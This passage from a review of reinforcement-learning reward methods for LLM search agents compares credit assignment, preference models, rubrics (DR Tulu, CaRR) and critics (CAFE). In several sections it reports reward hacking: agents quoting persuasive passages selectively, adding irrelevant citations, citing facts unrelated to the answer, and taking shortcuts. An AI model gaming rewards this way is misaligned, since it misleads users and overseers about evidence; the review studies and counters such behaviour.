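| Overlap, trained agent | 4.20% | 10.48% | 40.15% | 26.51% |
| Overlap, untrained model | 7.87% | 7.64% | 36.02% | 8.66% |

Only GiGPO improved recall over the untrained model, by nearly 10 points. Training with the answer reward led the agent to retrieve more varied documents but fewer of the supporting ones. IGPO had the highest overlap, though its query writing was only partly responsible. The untrained model repeated almost as many documents when it continued from IGPO's search history, probably because the agent had kept searching after finding most of what the search engine could return.

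Zhao and colleagues attribute GiGPO's shorter searches to its discount on delayed rewards. Suppose two attempts have just identified Spears and both then answer correctly, one after one more search and the other after three more. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the next search is worth 0.9 in the shorter attempt and 0.73 in the longer one. Standardising these values gives +1 and −1, so the update strongly favours the shorter attempt even though both answers were correct. This explanation fits the data well, as GiGPO made the fewest searches in four of the five main settings.

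They argue that IGPO has the opposite effect because it gives a reward at every step, so when the answer is wrong, the gains from searching dominate the update and push the agent to search more. This argument is less convincing because their version of IGPO discounts later rewards too. It also subtracts the group's average gain from each gain, so an extra search gets a positive reward of its own only if its gain is above that average.

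IGPO also did not consistently lead to more searching. With each of the four larger batch sizes tested on Qwen3-8B, agents trained with IGPO averaged about 1.5 searches, fewer than those trained with the answer reward. In training with a limit of 32 turns, IGPO averaged 2.16 searches and the answer reward 5.40 according to the paper's tables, but both averaged about eight according to the text. The agent that averaged three searches had apparently learned a fixed habit, since it still averaged three in testing when allowed 32 turns instead of 4.

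### Training searching and answering in separate stages

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) examines how training with an exact-match reward affects the way an agent searches. It counts three faults: answering without a search, repeating a query, and sending a malformed or empty one. After this training, 23.4 per cent of a 3-billion-parameter agent's attempts had at least one fault. Those attempts scored 19.8 per cent on exact match, compared with 52.0 per cent for the rest.

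As with long reasoning, hard questions may explain part of this gap. Two thirds of the attempts that failed to retrieve the answer had none of these faults, so searching well takes more than avoiding them.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* how an answer reward can stop encouraging useful searches. Suppose two of four attempts retrieve evidence containing the answer, but only one of them uses it correctly, and one of the other two guesses correctly from memory. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. The advantages of the two attempts that found the evidence sum to zero, so retrieving it earns no credit overall. In general, the total credit for attempts that found the evidence is proportional to how much more often they answer correctly than the others.

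Training raised the Search-R1 agent's accuracy on all seven test sets, but on Bamboogle the share of its correct answers that also appeared in a retrieved passage fell from 84.0 to 42.9 per cent.

The method in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, called DeSA, trains the two skills in turn. In the first stage, the reward is 1 if any retrieved passage contains the answer, whatever the agent then says. In the second, the reward is exact match. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over the usual seven test sets:

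| Training | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.336 |
| Both rewards at once, weighted equally | 0.350 |
| Retrieval first, then exact match | 0.363 |

About half of the gain over the exact-match baseline came from rewarding retrieval at all, and the rest from separating the stages. The 7-billion-parameter agent improved from 0.396 to 0.418. Both baseline scores come from the original Search-R1 paper, so differences between the two sets of experiments may account for some of the gain.

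In the first stage, exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, while retrieval kept improving. The agent could earn its reward without answering well. Starting the second stage after this drop made training less stable and much slower to recover.

The share of attempts with a fault fell from 14.6 per cent after the first stage to 7.0 per cent after the second, and retrieval improved slightly. An exact-match reward therefore improved searching once the agent had learned the basics, which suggests that the reward's weakness depends partly on how well the agent can search when training begins.

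### Changing how the answer's credit is shared

Liu, Chen and colleagues use a single stage and adjust each token's advantage by at most 10 per cent. When a search finds the answer but the final response is wrong, their method penalises the search less and the response more. It also rewards a correct answer from memory slightly less if the corpus contains the evidence. The method raised average exact match from 37.4 to 43.1 for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 46.3 to 52.6 for a 30-billion-parameter one. It changes nothing in groups with tied rewards, so its gains support Huang and colleagues' finding that crediting searches also helps in groups whose rewards differ.

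Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, redistribute credit among the searches of successful attempts only. A language model judges which searches found new evidence and came with correct reasoning about it. In the perfume example, the three searches would receive +3, +3 and 0 instead of +2 each. The pointless search would lose the credit it kept under Huang and colleagues' method. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average exact match rose from 29.88 to 31.38. The test had only 400 questions, so the gain is about six questions.

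### Why the studies disagree

The next table gives each method's change in score compared with an answer reward. The changes are in exact-match points, except for Huang and colleagues, who report F1.

| Study | What earns credit | Model size | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, testing IGPO | A rise in the answer's probability | 7B and 8B | −15.8 to +0.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Annotated passages, per query | 4B | +3.1 |
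| *Beyond Outcome Reward* | Retrieving the answer, in a first stage | 3B and 7B | +2.7 and +2.2 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Retrieving the answer and using it | 3B and 30B | +5.7 and +6.3 |

One likely reason for the disagreement is that credit based on a probability depends on how well the model can read a passage, while credit based on annotation counts the passage as evidence regardless. Probabilities also differ slightly between almost any two attempts, even when neither found better evidence, so standardising them can magnify noise.

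Probabilities can still be used to assign credit. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the correct answer's probability from only the question and retrieved documents, whereas IGPO also includes the agent's reasoning and queries. Each search receives credit for the rise in log-probability from just before it to the end of the attempt, so a search that identifies the singer also gets credit when the next one finds her birthplace. A search that returns only previously retrieved documents can't receive positive credit in this way.

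This method beat an otherwise identical answer-only baseline by 1.03 points at 3 billion parameters and 4.80 at 7 billion, and beat GiGPO at both sizes. It limits the extra credit to 0.2 in either direction, whereas the version of IGPO that Zhao and colleagues tested uses the standardised gains at full weight. That limit may explain some of the difference in stability. The larger gain at 7 billion fits Zhao and colleagues' view that stronger models provide more useful probabilities, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

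The training questions and corpus matter too. Zhao and colleagues' main comparison used a corpus that contained the evidence for every question, which makes a right answer a better sign of a useful search. Most of the other studies used the original 2018 Wikipedia, which lacks the evidence for some questions. Lucky answers to those questions add noise to the answer reward, which leaves more errors for step-level credit to correct. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the answer reward fell from first place to third when they trained on the original corpus. Huang and colleagues' synthetic questions suit a reward for evidence coverage, because each comes with the passages needed to measure it.

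Finally, researchers have more reason to tune a method they propose than the methods they compare it with. Zhao and colleagues were not promoting a method of their own, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that results on their seven test sets informed their development decisions, so their gain of 3.1 points may be too high. The gain stayed between 2.6 and 3.5 points when they left out each test set in turn, so it does not depend on any single one. However, they report no repeated training runs, which would show how much of the gain was chance.

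## Human preferences, critics and rubrics

Rewards that need a known answer don't work for open-ended requests, which are common. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected prompts from people using search-equipped models on a public website. Only 19.3 per cent of the prompts were requests for a simple fact. Most of the others were requests for analysis, recommendations, guidance or a synthesis of several sources. To train an agent on such requests, developers need another way to judge its answers.

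### From choices to a score

People can often say which of two long answers they prefer, even when neither has a reference to match. A reward model turns many such choices into a score. It is a language model that takes a question and an answer as input and outputs a single number, s. The Bradley-Terry model links the scores of answers A and B to the probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

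If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the rater will choose A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. If the rater chooses B, training also changes the scores 2.7 times as strongly as if the rater had chosen A (0.73 against 0.27), and moves them closer together. After thousands of comparisons, the model can score new answers without a rater.

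Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 mean the same as −5 and −6. A higher score predicts that people will prefer an answer, whether or not it is true.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied this method to an early search agent. They gave versions of GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, a text-only browser that let them search with Bing, follow links and save quotations as references. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, nearly all to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). Each comparison took around 10 minutes, so all of them together took roughly 3,600 hours.

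Contractors judged the sources, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then gave an overall preference. Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the overall preference. They tried adding some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve the model's accuracy.

Nakano and colleagues used the reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the reward was the score at the end of an attempt, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation model. In best-of-64 selection, the model produced 64 answers and a program returned the one with the highest score. Raters preferred the selected answers to the imitation model's 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for answers from the model trained with PPO. Combining the two methods added little. The researchers suggest that 64 attempts let the model visit more websites, and that reinforcement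 learning more easily exploits errors in the reward model.

WebGPT's best-known results therefore come from selecting among answers, without reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the selected answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. The team removed WebGPT's references for the Reddit comparison because Reddit answers rarely have any.

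The contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported an answer, and did not have to research whether it was true. The model had chosen the references, so an agent can get better ratings by quoting convincing passages and leaving out contrary evidence. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

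Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters for a narrower judgement. Their 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, supports each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. It does not learn to search, because a program sends the user's question straight to Google. Raters compared two answers, marked whether each was plausible and supported by its quotation, and then chose the one they preferred. A 7-billion-parameter reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer raters preferred and whether an answer was both plausible and supported. Both the raters and the reward model were given the quotation but not the rest of the document.

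The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported, on small subsets of Natural Questions and ELI5.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 or fewer | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or fewer | 74.8% | 66.9% |

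Reinforcement learning improved the first answer by about 10 points on both sets, but selection helped more. The subsets contained only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. The 5-point loss from adding reinforcement learning to selection on Natural Questions may therefore be due to chance.

Raters preferred GopherCite's best answers to the human reference answers 49.5 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, and to highly voted Reddit answers 42.9 per cent of the time on ELI5. The ELI5 figure is lower than WebGPT's 69 per cent partly because Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, and those answers tend to be better.

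The reward model also let the program abstain without further training. When the program replaced the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of answers with "I don't know", the share of plausible and supported answers among the rest rose to about 90 per cent on Natural Questions and 80 per cent on ELI5.

However, a supporting quotation did not guarantee that an answer was true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that having to quote a source makes the true answer harder to give, because hardly any page says that the drink does not make wings grow.

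### What users reward in search answers

WebGPT's contractors had detailed instructions and were paid for their time, unlike most people who use a search agent. To study the preferences of ordinary users, Miroyan and colleagues analysed 12,652 votes cast over seven weeks in 2025. Each user asked a question, received answers from two anonymous models and could vote for one. The analysis adds features of the answers, such as their difference in length, to the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win.

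| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 |
| Citations of Wikipedia | −0.071 |

Having more irrelevant citations was associated with user preference almost as strongly as having more supporting ones. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one ahead by one unit on the normalised scale would win 57.1 per cent of votes if the lead were in supporting citations and 56.8 per cent if it were in irrelevant ones. Users also favoured longer answers, but less so on simple factual questions, where the coefficient for length fell to 0.156. Wikipedia citations may have done badly because its articles are often broad and can lag behind the news.

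These are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in ways that the analysis did not measure. The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from only about 800 conversations, and a language model judged whether the citations supported the answers. Three experts who reviewed 100 of the votes agreed with the users 68 per cent of the time, excluding ties, so the votes were not random. Still, a reward model trained on such votes would probably learn that more citations are better, and an agent could then earn reward by adding irrelevant ones.

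Preference votes may also encourage more searching. One commercial model won 63.9 per cent of its contests with a large amount of web text and 57.6 per cent with a medium amount. Two versions of GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

### DR Tulu: rubrics that change during training

Developers can replace most human votes with a rubric, a list of criteria for answering a particular question. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent this way to write long reports with citations. A language model writes the criteria, and a second one judges how well the report meets each of them. If criterion k has weight w_k and the judge gives it a grade J_k of 0, 0.5 or 1, the report scores

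$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

A fault has a negative weight. Suppose a report fully meets a criterion of weight 2, half meets one of weight 1, and contains a fault of weight −1. It scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5, compared with 0.83 without the fault.

Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and the first language model uses the results to write initial criteria. During training, this model reads all the current attempts at the question, including their searches, and proposes more criteria. Some of these reward a useful finding that the existing criteria missed. Others penalise a trick, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations more accurate. The program then drops new criteria on which every attempt gets the same grade, since they would have no effect under GRPO, and keeps those that separate the attempts most.

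The agent averaged 53.9 on four sets of research questions after being trained to imitate GPT-5, and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. The best earlier open agent, with 30 billion parameters, scored 50.0. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9, but some of its figures come from samples of 100 questions.

Changing the criteria during training accounted for only a small part of the gain, adding at most 2 points over the initial criteria alone. Searching before writing the initial criteria also helped a little. In shorter runs that started from a score of 54.7, the agent reached 54.8 with a single general instruction to the judge, 55.6 with criteria written without a search, and 56.7 with criteria written after a search. The method does not depend on a stronger judge. When the untrained 8-billion-parameter model both wrote the criteria and acted as judge, the agent reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps,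 compared with 59.6 using GPT-4.1 models.

A criterion against a reward-hacking trick works only if the language model detects the trick and at least one attempt avoids it. If every attempt uses the trick, they all get the same grade and the program drops the criterion. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean a better test score. This is consistent with reward hacking, but changing criteria also make training rewards hard to compare.

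The four test sets also use rubrics, so some of the improvement could come from learning to write for a rubric. However, accuracy on short factual questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, even though reinforcement learning used only long-form questions. This suggests that the agent also became better at finding information.

### CaRR: following citations to the answer

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to check how an agent reached a known short answer. Its method, CaRR, checks the citations in the final response, whereas VERITAS rewards written reasoning that uses the retrieved evidence. A language model first splits each training question into single facts, with blanks for the names the agent has to find. The perfume question splits into two facts, that a singer released Curious and that this singer was born in a certain city.

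A judge then looks for the missing names in the response and checks whether the pages the agent cited support each completed fact. Finally, a program starts from the answer and follows the supported facts through the names they share. The rubric reward is the fraction of all the facts that connect to the answer in this way.

Suppose four attempts all answer "McComb, Mississippi". Zhang and colleagues give the rubric reward a weight of 0.3, so a right answer receives 0.7 plus up to 0.3 from the rubric.

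| Final response | Supported facts | Connected to the answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Spears and cites pages for both facts | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | +1.51 |
| Names Spears and cites only a page on her birthplace | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | +0.30 |
| Names Spears and cites only a page on the perfume | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.90 |
| Does not name the singer | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.90 |

Exact match would give all four attempts an advantage of zero. Under CaRR, GRPO magnifies the differences in evidence, as it does with a small search penalty. This is useful here because it favours the attempt that a reader can check. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 regardless of what it cites.

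Zhang and colleagues divide each rubric reward by the highest one in its group, so the best-supported correct answer can earn the full reward even if it covers only some of the facts.

They trained agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 difficult synthetic questions. The agents had 64,000 tokens of context in training and were tested with both 64,000 and 128,000. The next table gives their average accuracy on four sets of hard search questions, including BrowseComp and GAIA.

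| Training | 4B, 64,000 | 4B, 128,000 | 30B, 64,000 | 30B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| With answer reward | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| With CaRR | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

With the longer limit, agents trained on the answer reward did slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. These agents tended to settle on an answer that fitted the last few clues without checking the others, and they made fewer tool calls as training went on. Agents trained with CaRR made fewer calls at first, then more. On BrowseComp questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents answered correctly, the CaRR agent used citations to link an average of 5.2 out of 10.1 facts to its answer, compared with 4.0 for the answer-reward agent.

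CaRR also provides a clear example of reward hacking. Without the connection check, the 4-billion-parameter agent learned to find names that satisfied single facts but had nothing to do with its answer, and its average accuracy fell from 36.6 to 31.9 per cent. Giving the rubric reward to wrong answers as well as correct ones reduced average accuracy to 27.1 per cent, which was lower than with the answer reward alone. Zhang and colleagues also limit the number of cited pages to 20 so that an agent cannot earn reward by citing everything it found, although irrelevant citations within that limit do not reduce the reward.

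This method uses people only to check the judge. In a manual review of 10 attempts, the judge had correctly assessed 97.7 per cent of the names and 95.1 per cent of the facts. The agent made those attempts before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether it later learned to write responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

### CAFE: a critic that learns with the agent

All of these scores come after an attempt has ended, too late to improve it. *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent ask for advice during the search. The same model then acts as a critic, reads the attempt so far and suggests what to do next, then continues as the agent.

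The model first learns these roles from corrected versions of its own failed attempts. A larger model finds the first bad step in a failed attempt, inserts a request for help and some advice, and continues the search from there. Training uses only the corrected attempts that reach the right answer.

In reinforcement learning, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Attempts that ask for help also receive a bonus or penalty based on the difference in success rates between attempts with and without help on the same question. Suppose four attempts ask for help and three are right, while one of four others is right. The difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the bonus has a weight of 0.2, each attempt that asked earns an extra 0.1, including the one that failed. Further requests in the same attempt carry a penalty. When help appears to have worked, the update also gives more credit to what the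 agent wrote after the advice and less to what it wrote before.

The gap may understate the value of good advice. An agent that asks for help mainly when it is stuck will often fail even if the advice is useful, while attempts that go smoothly count as successes without help.

After every 100 steps of agent training, Liu and colleagues train the critic on pairs of attempts that made similar searches before the request for advice. They label the advice from the successful attempt as preferred and the advice from the failed one as rejected. This preference training uses no human raters, but it requires a known answer to determine which attempt succeeded.

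They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultiHopQA and tested it on the usual seven sets. All versions below started from the same repaired attempts.

| Training | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Repaired attempts only | 40.8% |
| With answer reward | 49.7% |
| With IGPO's information gain | 50.4% |
| With credit for asking and using advice | 51.9% |
| With separate critic training as well | 52.5% |

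The full method beat IGPO by 2.1 points in this comparison. Most of its gain over the answer reward came from the new credit rules, and separate critic training added only 0.6 points. The critic mattered more on the training dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where replacing the initial critic with the final one raised the final agent's exact match from 80.6 to 84.0 per cent. Across the seven sets, 12.6 per cent of answers contained a claim that the retrieved evidence did not support, compared with 17.6 per cent after training with the answer reward.

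The critic cannot raise the correctness reward by approving a bad search, since that reward depends only on the answer. The bonus for asking is easier to exploit. An agent could ask for help it doesn't need on questions where other requests happened to coincide with success, although the penalty for repeated requests limits this. Because the agent and critic share a model, the critic may also miss the agent's errors, such as wrongly attributing the perfume to Beyoncé.

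### Comparison with information gain

These methods differ from information gain in what they need and in what they can detect.

| Signal | Needs a known answer | Main cost | Needless searches | Likely way to deceive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Yes | 6 per cent more training time in IG-Search, 92 per cent in InfoReasoner | Most versions give a repeated search no credit | Queries or notes that inflate the measure |
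| Human preference model | No | Thousands of hours of rating | Hidden if raters see only the answer and references | Persuasive writing and selective citations |
| DR Tulu | No | A language model writes and applies criteria throughout training | Penalised only if a criterion covers them | Reports written to please the judge |
| CaRR | Yes | A judge checks every attempt | No penalty | Citations that the judge misreads |
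| CAFE | Yes | Extra text during the search, and critic training | The critic can advise against them | Unneeded requests for help |

Of these signals, only preference models and DR Tulu's rubrics can train an agent directly on open-ended requests. Training on short answers may still carry over to these requests. On DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of research tasks that ask for reports, CaRR raised the 30-billion-parameter agent's score from 37.5 to 42.0, while the answer reward raised it to 39.3. DR Tulu's smaller agent went from 39.0 to 45.4 on the same benchmark. Training directly on reports seems to work better, but DR Tulu also had different worked examples and a final training run of 27,000 GPU-hours.

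Human ratings are expensive to collect, but a reward model trained on them can score any number of attempts. The ratings become less useful as the agent changes. WebGPT's reward model was trained mainly on answers produced by imitation and selection, which may be why it was easier to exploit under reinforcement learning. Rubrics and critics can stay useful as the agent changes, but they require more computation throughout training.

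Information gain is the most direct measure of a single search. WebGPT's reward model, by contrast, gives two agents the same score if they submit the same answer and references, even if one searched three times and the other thirty. CAFE's critic can identify unnecessary searches, and late in training its advice often mentioned repeated queries and redundant tool calls. But the reward does not penalize them, so the agent learns to avoid them only if doing so leads to more correct answers.

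Information gain is also harder to influence through presentation. A confident tone or an irrelevant citation can win a vote, but it does not normally make the reference answer more probable. This protection does not extend to open-ended questions.

None of the systems described here trained on people's ratings of individual searches. WebGPT came closest, since people showed the model how to search, but its reward model was trained on people's comparisons of whole answers. HiPRAG uses a language model to judge each step. A human rater reading the search record could spot a repeated query or a misread passage, but could not tell from the record alone whether the model already knew what it was looking up.
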